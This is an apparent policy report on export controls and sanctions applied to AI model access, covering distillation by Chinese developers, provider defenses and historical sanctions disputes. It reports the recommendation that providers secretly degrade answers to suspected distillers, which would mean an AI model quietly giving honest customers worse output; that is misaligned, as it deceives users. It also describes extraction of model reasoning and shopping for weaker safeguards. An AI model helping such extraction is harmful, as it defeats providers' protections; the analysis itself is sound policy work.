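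Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. An API key is the password that lets a company's software call the model. If a thief uses a Texas hospital's key, the provider sees a customer it has already checked, with a real address and payment history. Published sanctions settlements rarely involve stolen accounts, so they are a poor guide to how common stolen accounts will become.

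### Acquired businesses and helpful staff

SAP's American cloud businesses kept selling without proper sanctions checks for years after SAP bought them. No comparable case involving an AI developer is public. But AI developers also buy smaller companies, and an acquired start-up with its own customer database and link to the parent's model could easily repeat SAP's mistake.

The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in February that fraudsters had most often exploited its accounts for education, security research and start-ups, and that it had tightened the checks on those accounts. These programs are meant to ease access for people who may have no company or credit history. Their weakness resembled that of SAP's cloud units, in that one part of the business had easier rules and people seeking access found it.

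Staff who help customers get past the checks are a more serious risk, because they know what the checks are. Super Micro's co-founder is charged with conduct similar to the pseudonymous orders at Microsoft Russia, but involving AI hardware and at a far more senior level. Nobody has publicly accused an AI developer's staff of doing this.

But the motive exists. 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. (A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.) The company acknowledged that incentives in the industry often favor doing nothing, because distillers pay and defenses cost money. A salesperson with a quota would feel that pressure more directly than the company does, and such pressure helped Cadence keep a forbidden customer for more than five years.

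### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusations official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting by late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The White House had made a more general accusation in an April memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

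The agencies describe the same routes as Anthropic does, including proxy services, which they call "transfer stations", and third-party platforms that strip out user information. They add that developers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique in general, but object to unauthorized use on this scale.

Some of the details are questionable. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled a list of American models to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, and R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek did release updated versions of V3 later in the year, so the agencies may have meant those and got the dates wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI makes free for anyone to download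 and build on.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 was public for four days in June, before the Commerce Department's order shut it off, and again from July 1. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so it had less than three weeks to collect the data. That could be enough for the last stages of training but not for building the model from scratch. Anthropic's records support the claim that the campaigns happened, but these problems make the advisory a poor source for exactly who copied what, and when.

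The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February accusations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. A former head of a SenseTime research institute told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to hold back China's progress.

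China's government has mostly replied on their behalf. In July its commerce ministry rejected the accusations about K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. In September the ministry called the advisory groundless, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on these grounds, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

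Distillation is common, as the ministry says, and Anthropic itself says that developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones. But that does not address the complaint about fake accounts and stolen keys, which would be fraud however the model's answers were used.

Independent researchers have made the better objection that the evidence is lacking. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes several who said so in July, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. A developer can copy a rival's answers and also have good ideas of its own, and it is very hard to tell from the finished model how much each contributed.

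### What tighter checks achieved

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before an answer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillers value the reasoning most because a model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic now restricts access to that text and uses classifiers to block requests that try to extract it. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

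The measures can harm honest customers. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, and that since September 24 it has charged for blocked requests. A company that sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to ten blocked and still have to pay for them. The US agencies recommend the harsher step of subtly altering answers when a provider suspects distillation. An honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it.

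Anthropic also compared a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 with one trained on summaries of that reasoning. The first solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the second solved 71.8 percent. So withholding the full reasoning hurts copiers, but they can still train a capable model on the summaries.

Some outside evidence suggests that the measures are working. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by November 26. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The person expected the November chip rule to delay the model further, possibly beyond the first quarter of 2027. This account comes from a single unnamed source, and large models are often late for ordinary reasons.

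Copiers can also switch to another American company's model. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. Anthropic observed Z.ai's staff give up and switch to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because they judged the safeguards weaker. Shipping companies and banks have the same problem with sanctions, where customers move to whichever company checks least, but a Chinese developer needs only one good American model with weak safeguards.

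### Where the comparison with goods breaks down

If the authorities stop 90 percent of smuggled chips, the buyers end up with about a tenth of the computing power they wanted. Stopping the same share of a model's answers would achieve less, because anyone who has the answers can copy them without limit and sell them to several developers. If Anthropic had stopped 90 percent of the exchanges it attributed to Alibaba, the remaining 15 million would be almost as many as the three developers in the February report collected in total. If it had stopped 99 percent, Alibaba would still have had 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that report. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

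American law still applies to a smuggled chip when it changes owners, but an ordinary answer from a model is probably not subject to the EAR. The contract that forbids distillation binds only the customer who signed it. SenseTime bought its transcripts from a data vendor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic to break.

Ownership tests matter a great deal for subsidiaries, but they are nearly useless against accounts opened in false names. A 50 percent rule depends on knowing who owns the customer, and a false name leaves no owner to trace. Such a rule would stop Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from buying access openly, but it might push the subsidiary toward the proxy services its parent is accused of using.

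AI providers have an advantage over makers of goods because they receive every request and can act within hours. They also catch things that an investigator of physical goods would miss, such as the employer of the person behind an account. But the agencies rely on providers for most of this information, so the government may learn very little if a provider does not look or does not want to lose the customer.

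A model's answers also go out of date faster than chips do. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that depends on copying has to return for each new model, which gives the provider another chance to catch it. Closing the developer's accounts cannot recover what it has already taken, but can stop it from copying the next model.

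## What happens when other governments object?

The country where a subsidiary is incorporated may forbid it to obey US law, and can order it to make a sale that the US prohibits. The subsidiary then has to break one country's law or the other's.

Suppose a customer in Tehran asks the American developer's Irish subsidiary for a subscription to a hosted model. The US Iran regulations forbid the sale and make the American parent liable for it, while European Union law forbids the subsidiary from refusing because of those regulations. Complying with one law does not excuse breaking the other, although OFAC can license the sale and the European Commission can permit the refusal. Governments have disputed cases like this since at least the 1960s, and the United States has sometimes backed down.

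### Trailers for China

In the 1960s the French truck maker Berliet ordered a large number of trailers from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and the US embargo on China covered foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. After US authorities began to investigate, the American side told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France and threatened to sue.

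Fruehauf-France's French directors took their American colleagues to court. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a summary for law students, the commercial court found that Berliet provided 40 percent of the company's export business and that canceling could cost more than five million francs in damages. If the company collapsed, more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs. The court put a temporary administrator in charge and told the company to complete the contract, and the Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in 1965.

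Once a French court had put an administrator in charge of the subsidiary, the US Treasury accepted that the American parent no longer controlled it and did not pursue a penalty.

The embargo stayed in place, and it hurt Canada more than any other country because Americans owned so much of Canadian industry. It stopped one sale of 1,000 Canadian-made vehicles to China. In December 1969, the US Treasury let foreign subsidiaries sell non-strategic goods to China, provided that they used no US dollar accounts and no merchandise of US origin. The change came because President Nixon wanted better relations with China, and the benefit to Canada was incidental. Corcoran, in *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, points out that the condition on US merchandise could still block a sale of Canadian newsprint if the mill had used American chemicals. He also notes that the Treasury still claimed authority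 over the subsidiaries and had only licensed some of their trade.

### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government imposed martial law, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European companies were supplying much of the machinery. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting the patented rotors those companies needed, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

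According to a February government paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions* (CIA, 1982), the State Department opposed extending the sanctions to foreign subsidiaries and licensees (companies that make goods under license from an American firm) while it was still asking allies to adopt similar measures. In June the allies signed a joint declaration on trade with the East, but the French president, François Mitterrand, then denied that it would affect French credit to the Soviet Union. On June 18 Reagan extended the sanctions to equipment that subsidiaries and licensees made abroad, saying he wanted to advance reconciliation in Poland (Reagan Library, 1982). *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) attributes his decision partly to the lack of agreement among the allies. The new rules covered contracts already in progress, so a European company that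 obeyed could owe the Soviet Union damages.

The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, sent the US government a legal objection in August. It argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated and has its registered office, whoever owns the shares. It also rejected control based on American parts or patents, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality." It accepted that a state may sometimes regulate foreign conduct that threatens its security, but said Reagan had used his foreign policy powers, not his national security ones. Finally, it pointed out that American law forbids American companies to join other countries' boycotts of friendly nations.

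The Reagan administration answered that what mattered was who really controlled a subsidiary, and that an act of Congress would prevail over international law if the two conflicted. The argument about control was awkward, since the Supreme Court had held in June, the month Reagan extended the ban, that a New York company wholly owned by Japanese shareholders was American because it was incorporated in New York. That case concerned job discrimination.

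France, Britain, West Germany and Italy all said they would defy the sanctions, according to a news report from that September in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The test case was Dresser France, which belonged to Dresser Industries of Dallas and had agreed to supply 21 compressors. The French government ordered it to deliver them, and on August 26 it shipped three. Appleton (1984), in *Dresser Industries*, recounts that the Commerce Department asked for an order denying the company export privileges two hours after the ship sailed and got it the same day. More orders followed:

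| Company | Country | What it shipped | Date of US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresser France | France | Three compressors | August 26 |
| Creusot-Loire | France | Took part in the Dresser shipment | August 26 |
| Nuovo Pignone | Italy | Two turbines with General Electric rotors | September 4 |
| John Brown | Britain | Six turbines with General Electric rotors | September 9 |
| AEG-Kanis | West Germany | Two turbines with rotors made under General Electric's license | October 5 |
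| Mannesmann | West Germany | Took part in the AEG-Kanis shipment | October 5 |

Dresser argued that France had compelled its subsidiary to ship, and that employees who refused faced penalties under French law. The administration replied that Dresser France had encouraged the French order and had not tried to avoid it. It also produced testimony that an executive in Dresser's compressor business could have told the subsidiary to obey either government and had chosen the French one. A federal court twice refused to block the denial order, without deciding whether American law could bind Dresser France.

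The Dutch company Sensor Nederland, also American-owned, took the opposite side and refused to deliver equipment used in the search for oil because Reagan's rules forbade it. Its French customer sued, and on September 17 a court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver, in the case reported as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992). The judge treated Sensor as Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands. Appleton adds that, under the ruling, the United States could have relied on the need to protect itself only if its security or creditworthiness had been at stake.

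Reagan withdrew the sanctions on November 13, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, though France denied having made any such agreement. Poland was still under martial law. A House committee estimated that the United States lost more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs because of the sanctions. Congress's technology office found that they seemed to have had little effect on the Soviet Union.

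The Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) praised the policy for drawing attention to the Soviet economy's weakness and to the danger of relying on Soviet energy. The warning about energy looked stronger forty years later, when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. But the sanctions did not stop the pipeline, which was delivering gas by 1984.

### What the United States gave up

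The State Department promised to consult allies more and to interfere less with existing contracts, but still maintained that the United States could regulate foreign subsidiaries when its interests required it. In 1985 Congress limited the President's power to break existing contracts, but it did not adopt a House proposal to end foreign policy controls abroad unless Congress specifically authorized them.

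In practice, though, Washington has since rarely relied on ownership alone, except against Cuba and Iran. It has mostly based its claims on American goods, technology or dollars. These claims cause fewer disputes, even though the European Community rejected control over goods as firmly as control over companies. Voetelink (2022), in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, thinks the best explanation is consent, because a European firm that buys American technology usually signs a document agreeing to be bound by US controls.

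He admits that the consent may be forced, since many customers have no other supplier. The European Community had objected to such clauses in 1982, arguing that private contracts could not give a government powers that international law denied it. Consent also explains US control over military equipment, whose buyers sign detailed agreements, better than it explains the foreign direct product rules. When a chipmaker in Taiwan bought its machines, it may not have agreed to anything that would cover a rule written years later for Huawei.

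### The EU Blocking Statute

A blocking law forbids companies to obey particular foreign laws. Britain strengthened its own in 1980, mainly because of American antitrust cases. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in November 1996, after Congress passed two laws aimed at foreign companies that invested in Cuba, Iran or Libya. One of them, the Helms-Burton Act, let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies that used it.

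The statute has four main parts:

- EU companies may not comply with the American laws listed in its annex.
- EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.
- A company that loses money because of the listed laws can sue whoever caused the loss.
- A company whose interests the laws affect must tell the Commission within 30 days.

A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with US sanctions if refusing would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. Clearstream, a German securities depository, got permission to follow the US sanctions on Iran, and an EU court upheld the permission in 2023 after an Iranian-owned investor challenged it.

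The annex to the EU blocking statute lists American laws on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so an Irish subsidiary that turns away a Chinese customer because of American chip controls does not breach the statute. According to the Commission's guidance, the statute covers an American company's EU subsidiaries but not its EU branches. When a listed law applies, a Delaware company's Irish subsidiary therefore faces both the American rule and the statute, while a Dublin branch faces only the American rule.

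In 2007, the American investment firm Cerberus bought the Austrian bank BAWAG, which brought the bank under the US embargo on Cuba. BAWAG closed its Cuban customers' accounts, and Austria began proceedings against it under the EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the embargo. After the US Treasury issued a license, BAWAG restored the accounts and Austria dropped the case.

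In its early years the statute was part of a broader EU campaign that won concessions from the United States. The EU brought a case against the Helms-Burton Act at the World Trade Organization, then suspended the case while the two sides negotiated. In 1998 the Clinton administration waived sanctions on a $2 billion gas investment in Iran led by the French oil company Total. Successive presidents suspended the right to sue under the act, six months at a time, until 2019, when President Trump let the lawsuits begin.

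### Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland

In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the EU added the reinstated Iran sanctions to the annex of its blocking statute. The change took effect on August 7, the day the first of those sanctions returned.

Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of the German group Deutsche Telekom, provided telephone and internet lines to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank. OFAC blocked the bank on November 5, 2018. Eleven days later Telekom gave notice ending all of its contracts, and it gave similar notice to other customers with Iranian links. About half of Deutsche Telekom's revenue came from the United States. Bank Melli sued, and a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to apply the statute. The court answered in December 2021:

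1. The ban on complying applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything.
2. A company can normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was complying with a listed American law, the company has to prove that it had another reason.
3. A national court can annul the termination, but it must consider whether the company's likely losses would be out of proportion. It should take into account whether the company asked the Commission for permission, which Telekom had not done.

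The second answer made the statute more useful to customers, because evidence of a company's reasons is usually hidden in its own files. The third answer weakened the statute for the customers who needed it most. Companies with large American businesses have the strongest motive to obey the US government, and they can most easily argue that resisting would cost too much.

### Why companies obeyed Washington anyway

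Total left a gas project in Iran in 2018, although the EU's newly updated blocking statute formally protected it from US sanctions. It had spent less than €40 million on the project, while American banks took part in more than 90 percent of the company's financing and it had more than $10 billion invested in the United States.

Companies also faced much larger penalties from the United States than under the EU's Blocking Statute. Germany's maximum fine for breaching the statute is €500,000, whereas BNP Paribas paid US authorities $8.97 billion. Voetelink reports that the Dutch bank ING paid $619 million over dollar payments that passed through the United States. A customer can make it more expensive to obey US sanctions by suing, as Bank Melli did, but a company can often find a plausible commercial reason to drop a customer that is expensive to serve.

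Companies also obey sanctions that have not yet been imposed on them. When Congress threatened sanctions on vessels laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, the Dutch-Swiss company Allseas stopped work almost immediately. DNV GL, the Norwegian firm certifying the project, followed. Both companies could have continued under their own countries' laws.

In 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company meant to give exporters another way to trade with Iran, without moving dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and its owners closed it in 2023.

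### China's countermeasures

China has copied the blocking approach and gone well beyond it. In January 2021 its commerce ministry issued rules for cases in which a foreign law stops a Chinese company from trading normally with a third country. The company must report this within 30 days, and the ministry can forbid compliance with the foreign law. The ministry published no such order in the next four years.

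China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 covers foreign measures against China itself. It lets the government freeze assets and ban transactions in retaliation, and it forbids anyone to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens or organizations. A Chinese company harmed by such help can sue. Regulations issued in March 2025 added detailed procedures.

This puts an American company's Shanghai subsidiary in much the same position as Sensor. If it stops supplying a customer because BIS has listed that customer, it may be sued in China, and if it keeps supplying American items, it may face enforcement by BIS. It can give a commercial reason for stopping, as European companies do. But China can also punish the wider group by detaining its staff or shutting it out of the Chinese market, which is a more serious threat than a €500,000 fine.

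China's lists work more like the Entity List. In April 2025, China barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities. It later suspended the ban, and most recently extended the suspension by two months from November 10, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters still have to apply for licenses. Ma (2026) reports the same extension in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* for 11 companies on a separate "unreliable entity list". Chinese firms need approval to trade with these companies.

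On October 9, 2025, ten days after BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, China claimed authority over foreign-made goods. Its new rule required a license for products made abroad if Chinese rare earths (metals used in magnets and many electronic devices) made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. It also covered products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, much as the foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American tools. China would generally refuse licenses to companies at least half owned by a party on its control lists.

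Under the US de minimis rule, a German scanner worth $100,000 can usually contain up to $25,000 of controlled American parts before US controls apply, but $100 of Chinese rare-earth material would have been enough to bring it under the Chinese rule. Enforcing the Chinese rule on every motor and hard drive would have been very difficult. But China could have enforced it selectively by withholding supplies, because it refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

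China's main provisions on foreign-made goods were due to start on December 1, but China suspended them in November as part of the trade deal that also suspended the Affiliates Rule. Ma reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to extend the broader arrangement until January 10, 2027.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

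The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. A Singaporean could keep using a restricted model running in Shanghai, but the model's developer might need a license to install it on its own subsidiary's servers in Singapore. This is nearly the opposite of the US position in June, when the Commerce Department restricted even remote use. China has a commercial reason for the exemption, since its AI companies want foreign customers.

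### When objections have worked

Other governments have had the most success when they could withhold something Washington wanted. In 1982 the compressors and turbines were in European factories, so the sanctions could not work without European help. Reagan also wanted the allies to agree on a wider trade policy. In 2025 China could hold up materials that American manufacturers needed within weeks.

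Blocking laws have done much less on their own. They require companies to ignore an American threat without reducing it. After 2018 the EU had a revised statute, a payment company and the support of its largest members, but the US sanctions on Iran stayed in place. Because of the dispute, European companies had to spend money on legal advice, lost contracts and faced lawsuits like Bank Melli's.

Even in the successful cases, it is hard to tell how much foreign pressure mattered. American manufacturers and members of Congress also opposed the pipeline sanctions, and the Clinton administration waived the sanctions on Total while it was exploring better relations with Iran. The concessions could also be temporary. Trump ended the Helms-Burton suspensions, and the Affiliates Rule may return in January.

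### Allies and the June directive

The June 2026 order requiring licenses for foreigners to use Anthropic's best models affected allies as much as rivals. Anthropic called it disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Little is publicly known about what allied governments told Washington. None is known to have used a blocking law or retaliated, and public accounts attribute the order's withdrawal to Anthropic's new safeguards and its promises to the Commerce Department.

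The June order lasted only 18 days, which gave allied governments little time to do more. By comparison, more than two months passed between Reagan's extension of the pipeline ban and Dresser France's first shipment. The EU's blocking statute also did not apply, because its annex does not list American export controls.

Even a statute that did apply would have helped little. Anthropic's European customers have contracts with its Irish company, so an Irish court could in theory have ordered that company to restore their service, as the Dutch court ordered Sensor to deliver. But Sensor could supply the equipment itself. An Irish company that only signs contracts and sends invoices, while its American parent controls the model, could not restore the service itself. The court could award damages, but Anthropic's terms exclude liability for suspending a service.

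The remaining option is to depend less on American models. Woodward and Rogoyski, two British academics, recommend negotiating guarantees of access, pooling resources among neighboring countries and running models on domestic computers. They doubt that most countries can train their own leading models. The cost of training one rises by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for advanced AI.

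Countries can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, without US permission. But the best ones are Chinese and trail the leading closed models. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 could exploit 41 recent flaws in browser software. It never reached the most serious level of attack, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, reached it on about 20 of the flaws. This gap matters to a hospital that wants to find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does. Nobody can recall a copy the hospital has already downloaded, but under China's October proposal the developer might need the Chinese government's permission to release the next version.

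## What would it take to police AI access this way?

American banks have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments, and the US government relies on that work to enforce its sanctions. To police access to AI this way, the government would have to put similar duties on the companies that host models and rent out chips. It would have to tell them how to identify a customer, whose ownership counts and what their resellers must do. It would also need penalties, and enough investigators for companies to take the duties seriously.

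The United States has more of this in place for rented computing than for hosted models:

| Part | Rented computing | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | License for chips going to data centers abroad that rent enough to Chinese companies | Sanctions apply; export controls probably don't |
| Customer identification | BIS proposed a standard in 2024 but never finished it | Each company sets its own |
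| Ownership test | Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent | OFAC's 50 percent rule for blocked parties; otherwise each company's own |
| Resellers | The November rule counts indirect access | Mostly contract terms |
| Records | Exporters keep them for five years | Ten years for dealings under sanctions; otherwise the company decides |
| Disclosure | Voluntary, apart from reports on some chip shipments | Voluntary |
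| Penalties | Fines, prison, loss of future chips | The same fines and prison terms under sanctions; otherwise a closed account |
| Investigators | BIS | OFAC for sanctions; otherwise the companies themselves |

### The unfinished identification rule

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, which would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, among other things. American companies would have had to make sure that their foreign resellers complied, according to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence*. Microsoft, for example, would have been responsible if a reseller failed to collect customers' names.

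According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the proposal would also have required a cloud company to tell the Commerce Department whenever it knew of a deal with a foreigner that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. As in the EAR, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability.

BIS took comments on the proposal until April 29, 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists no step after that date. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, Biden's order on AI, in January 2025. He issued the other himself at the end of his first term, so BIS could probably still finish at least part of the rule.

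Even if the rule had been finished, it would have missed most hosted models. It covered services on which the customer can "deploy and run software that is not predefined", as Akin quotes it. Someone who rents a server can do that, but a Claude subscriber can only use the model that Anthropic provides. The rule would have covered a company that used Claude through a general cloud account, because the cloud provider would have had to identify that company anyway.

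Congress has two bills on the subject. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote use of an item only if that use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The think tank brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* (IAPS) supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Anthropic reported Alibaba's fake accounts to two senators that same month without such a law, so the bill's value may depend on how well it protects companies that report.

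### What sellers check now

In 2023 the policy researchers Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI computing. That still appears to be true inside the United States. Sanctions make it risky for AI companies not to know their customers, but no general rule specifies what they must ask.

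The companies' own checks vary. In 2025, OpenAI began asking organizations for a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Anthropic's ID checks do not help it apply its ownership rule, and the company has not explained how it finds out who owns a customer. Microsoft set up a team to research ownership in 16 languages after its sanctions case, so it may be better equipped to trace owners than any AI developer. But its known policy on selling OpenAI's models does not depend on who owns the customer.

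A government standard could require a corporate customer to certify who owns it. A false certificate would then be evidence of fraud, even if nobody checked it at the time. But the person signing can lie, as Kollmorgen found when its Turkish subsidiary gave it a false certificate.

### Records without reading the requests

Export and sanctions violations have typically taken years to surface, so investigators need old records. Many AI companies promise business customers that they will delete their requests within about a month. A government rule requiring the companies to keep every request for five years would create a large store of trade secrets and medical questions that would attract thieves.

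It could instead require companies to keep account records, such as who paid, from where, and how much they used. For rented computing, Egan and Heim propose a threshold based on total computing operations. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they could calculate a customer's total without looking at its data. At typical efficiency, an Nvidia H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so training a model with 10^26 operations would take around 70 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim also suggest that cloud companies issue warnings when a customer reaches set fractions of the threshold, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

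A customer can get around these warnings by splitting its work among cloud companies, as Ansari also notes. If the first warning came at a quarter of the threshold, a developer could rent 10 million chip-hours from each of seven companies without triggering one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run many smaller experiments. The cloud companies would have to compare records to notice, and they may worry that sharing customer data with competitors would raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish guidance on what the companies may share.

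### AI has no dollar clearing

Sanctions have worked best when a sale had to pass through an American company that could stop it. Most dollar payments between foreigners pass through an American bank, which allowed OFAC to penalize CSE TransTel. The bank can also refuse each new payment.

American AI companies are in a similar position with their own models. Only a few are at the frontier, every request reaches their servers, and they can close an account in minutes. In some ways their job is easier than a bank's, because a request often shows what the customer is doing, while a payment message may contain little more than two names and an amount.

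But each company sees only its own customers. When a Singapore firm uses a Chinese model in a Malaysian data center, no American company handles the request. The data center may run on American chips, but once they are installed, nobody in the United States has to approve how they are used. BIS can refuse to let the data center have more chips, which is more like closing a bank's account than stopping a single payment.

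The closest equivalent to dollar clearing would be a meter inside each chip that counts operations and stops when its license runs out. Ansari says this still needs research, and reports an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Ansari rates customer identification as achievable much sooner.

### Substitutes that anyone can download

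A customer that cannot buy an American model can download an open-weight one and run it on its own machines, where no provider can screen its requests or close its account.

How much open models weaken a screening regime depends on what the customer wants to do. In the British and American tests, China's Kimi K3 fell well short of the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. A restricted customer looking for the strongest hacking tool would lose something by switching to it, but one that wants to translate manuals or answer customers' emails would lose little. If open models stay a year behind the best closed ones, denying a customer the closed ones sets it back about a year.

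Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has proposed that cloud companies check these users instead. According to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026), he planned on December 8 to renew his call for a law requiring American cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behavior, partly to add protection around open-weight models. This makes sense for large users, who need many chips, but it would do little about small ones. A server with eight H100s can run many open-weight models, yet has about 1 percent of the computing power at which the November rule requires a license. A company can also buy such a server and keep it in its own office.

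Substitutes also make mistakes more damaging. A Singapore hospital that an American company wrongly refuses can install a Chinese model the same week instead of waiting for an appeal, and it may never come back.

### How many legitimate customers would a screen block?

Restricted customers are probably a small share of the total, so even an accurate screen could block more legitimate customers than restricted ones. No AI company publishes the figures needed to calculate this, so the numbers here are assumptions. Suppose a company has 1 million business customers abroad, and one in 1,000 is restricted. If its screen catches 80 percent of the restricted customers and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate ones, it would block 800 restricted customers and 9,990 legitimate ones.

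1. There are 1,000 restricted customers, and the screen catches 800.
2. There are 999,000 legitimate customers, and the screen blocks 9,990.
3. 9,990 ÷ 800 = 12.5, so the company turns away between 12 and 13 legitimate customers for each restricted one it catches.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| What changes | Restricted customers caught | Legitimate customers blocked | Blocked for each one caught |
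|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 800 | 9,990 | 12.5 |
| One customer in 10,000 is restricted | 80 | 9,999 | 125 |
| The screen catches only 20 percent, because customers hide their owners | 200 | 9,990 | 50 |
| The screen is right 95 percent of the time about both groups | 950 | 49,950 | 53 |
| The screen wrongly blocks only 0.1 percent | 800 | 999 | 1.2 |
| A wider rule restricts one customer in 50 | 16,000 | 9,800 | 0.6 |
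| Only 500 large renters of computing are screened, and one in ten is restricted | 40 | about 5 | 0.1 |

Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy for software that tells AI training apart from other computing jobs, in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. That rate gives one of the worst results here, even though it sounds high. Working out who owns a company is a different and probably harder problem.

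The wider rule scores much better partly because the table measures how well a screen applies a rule, not whether the rule is a good one. If a rule restricts every company with a Chinese parent, then refusing Volvo counts as a success.

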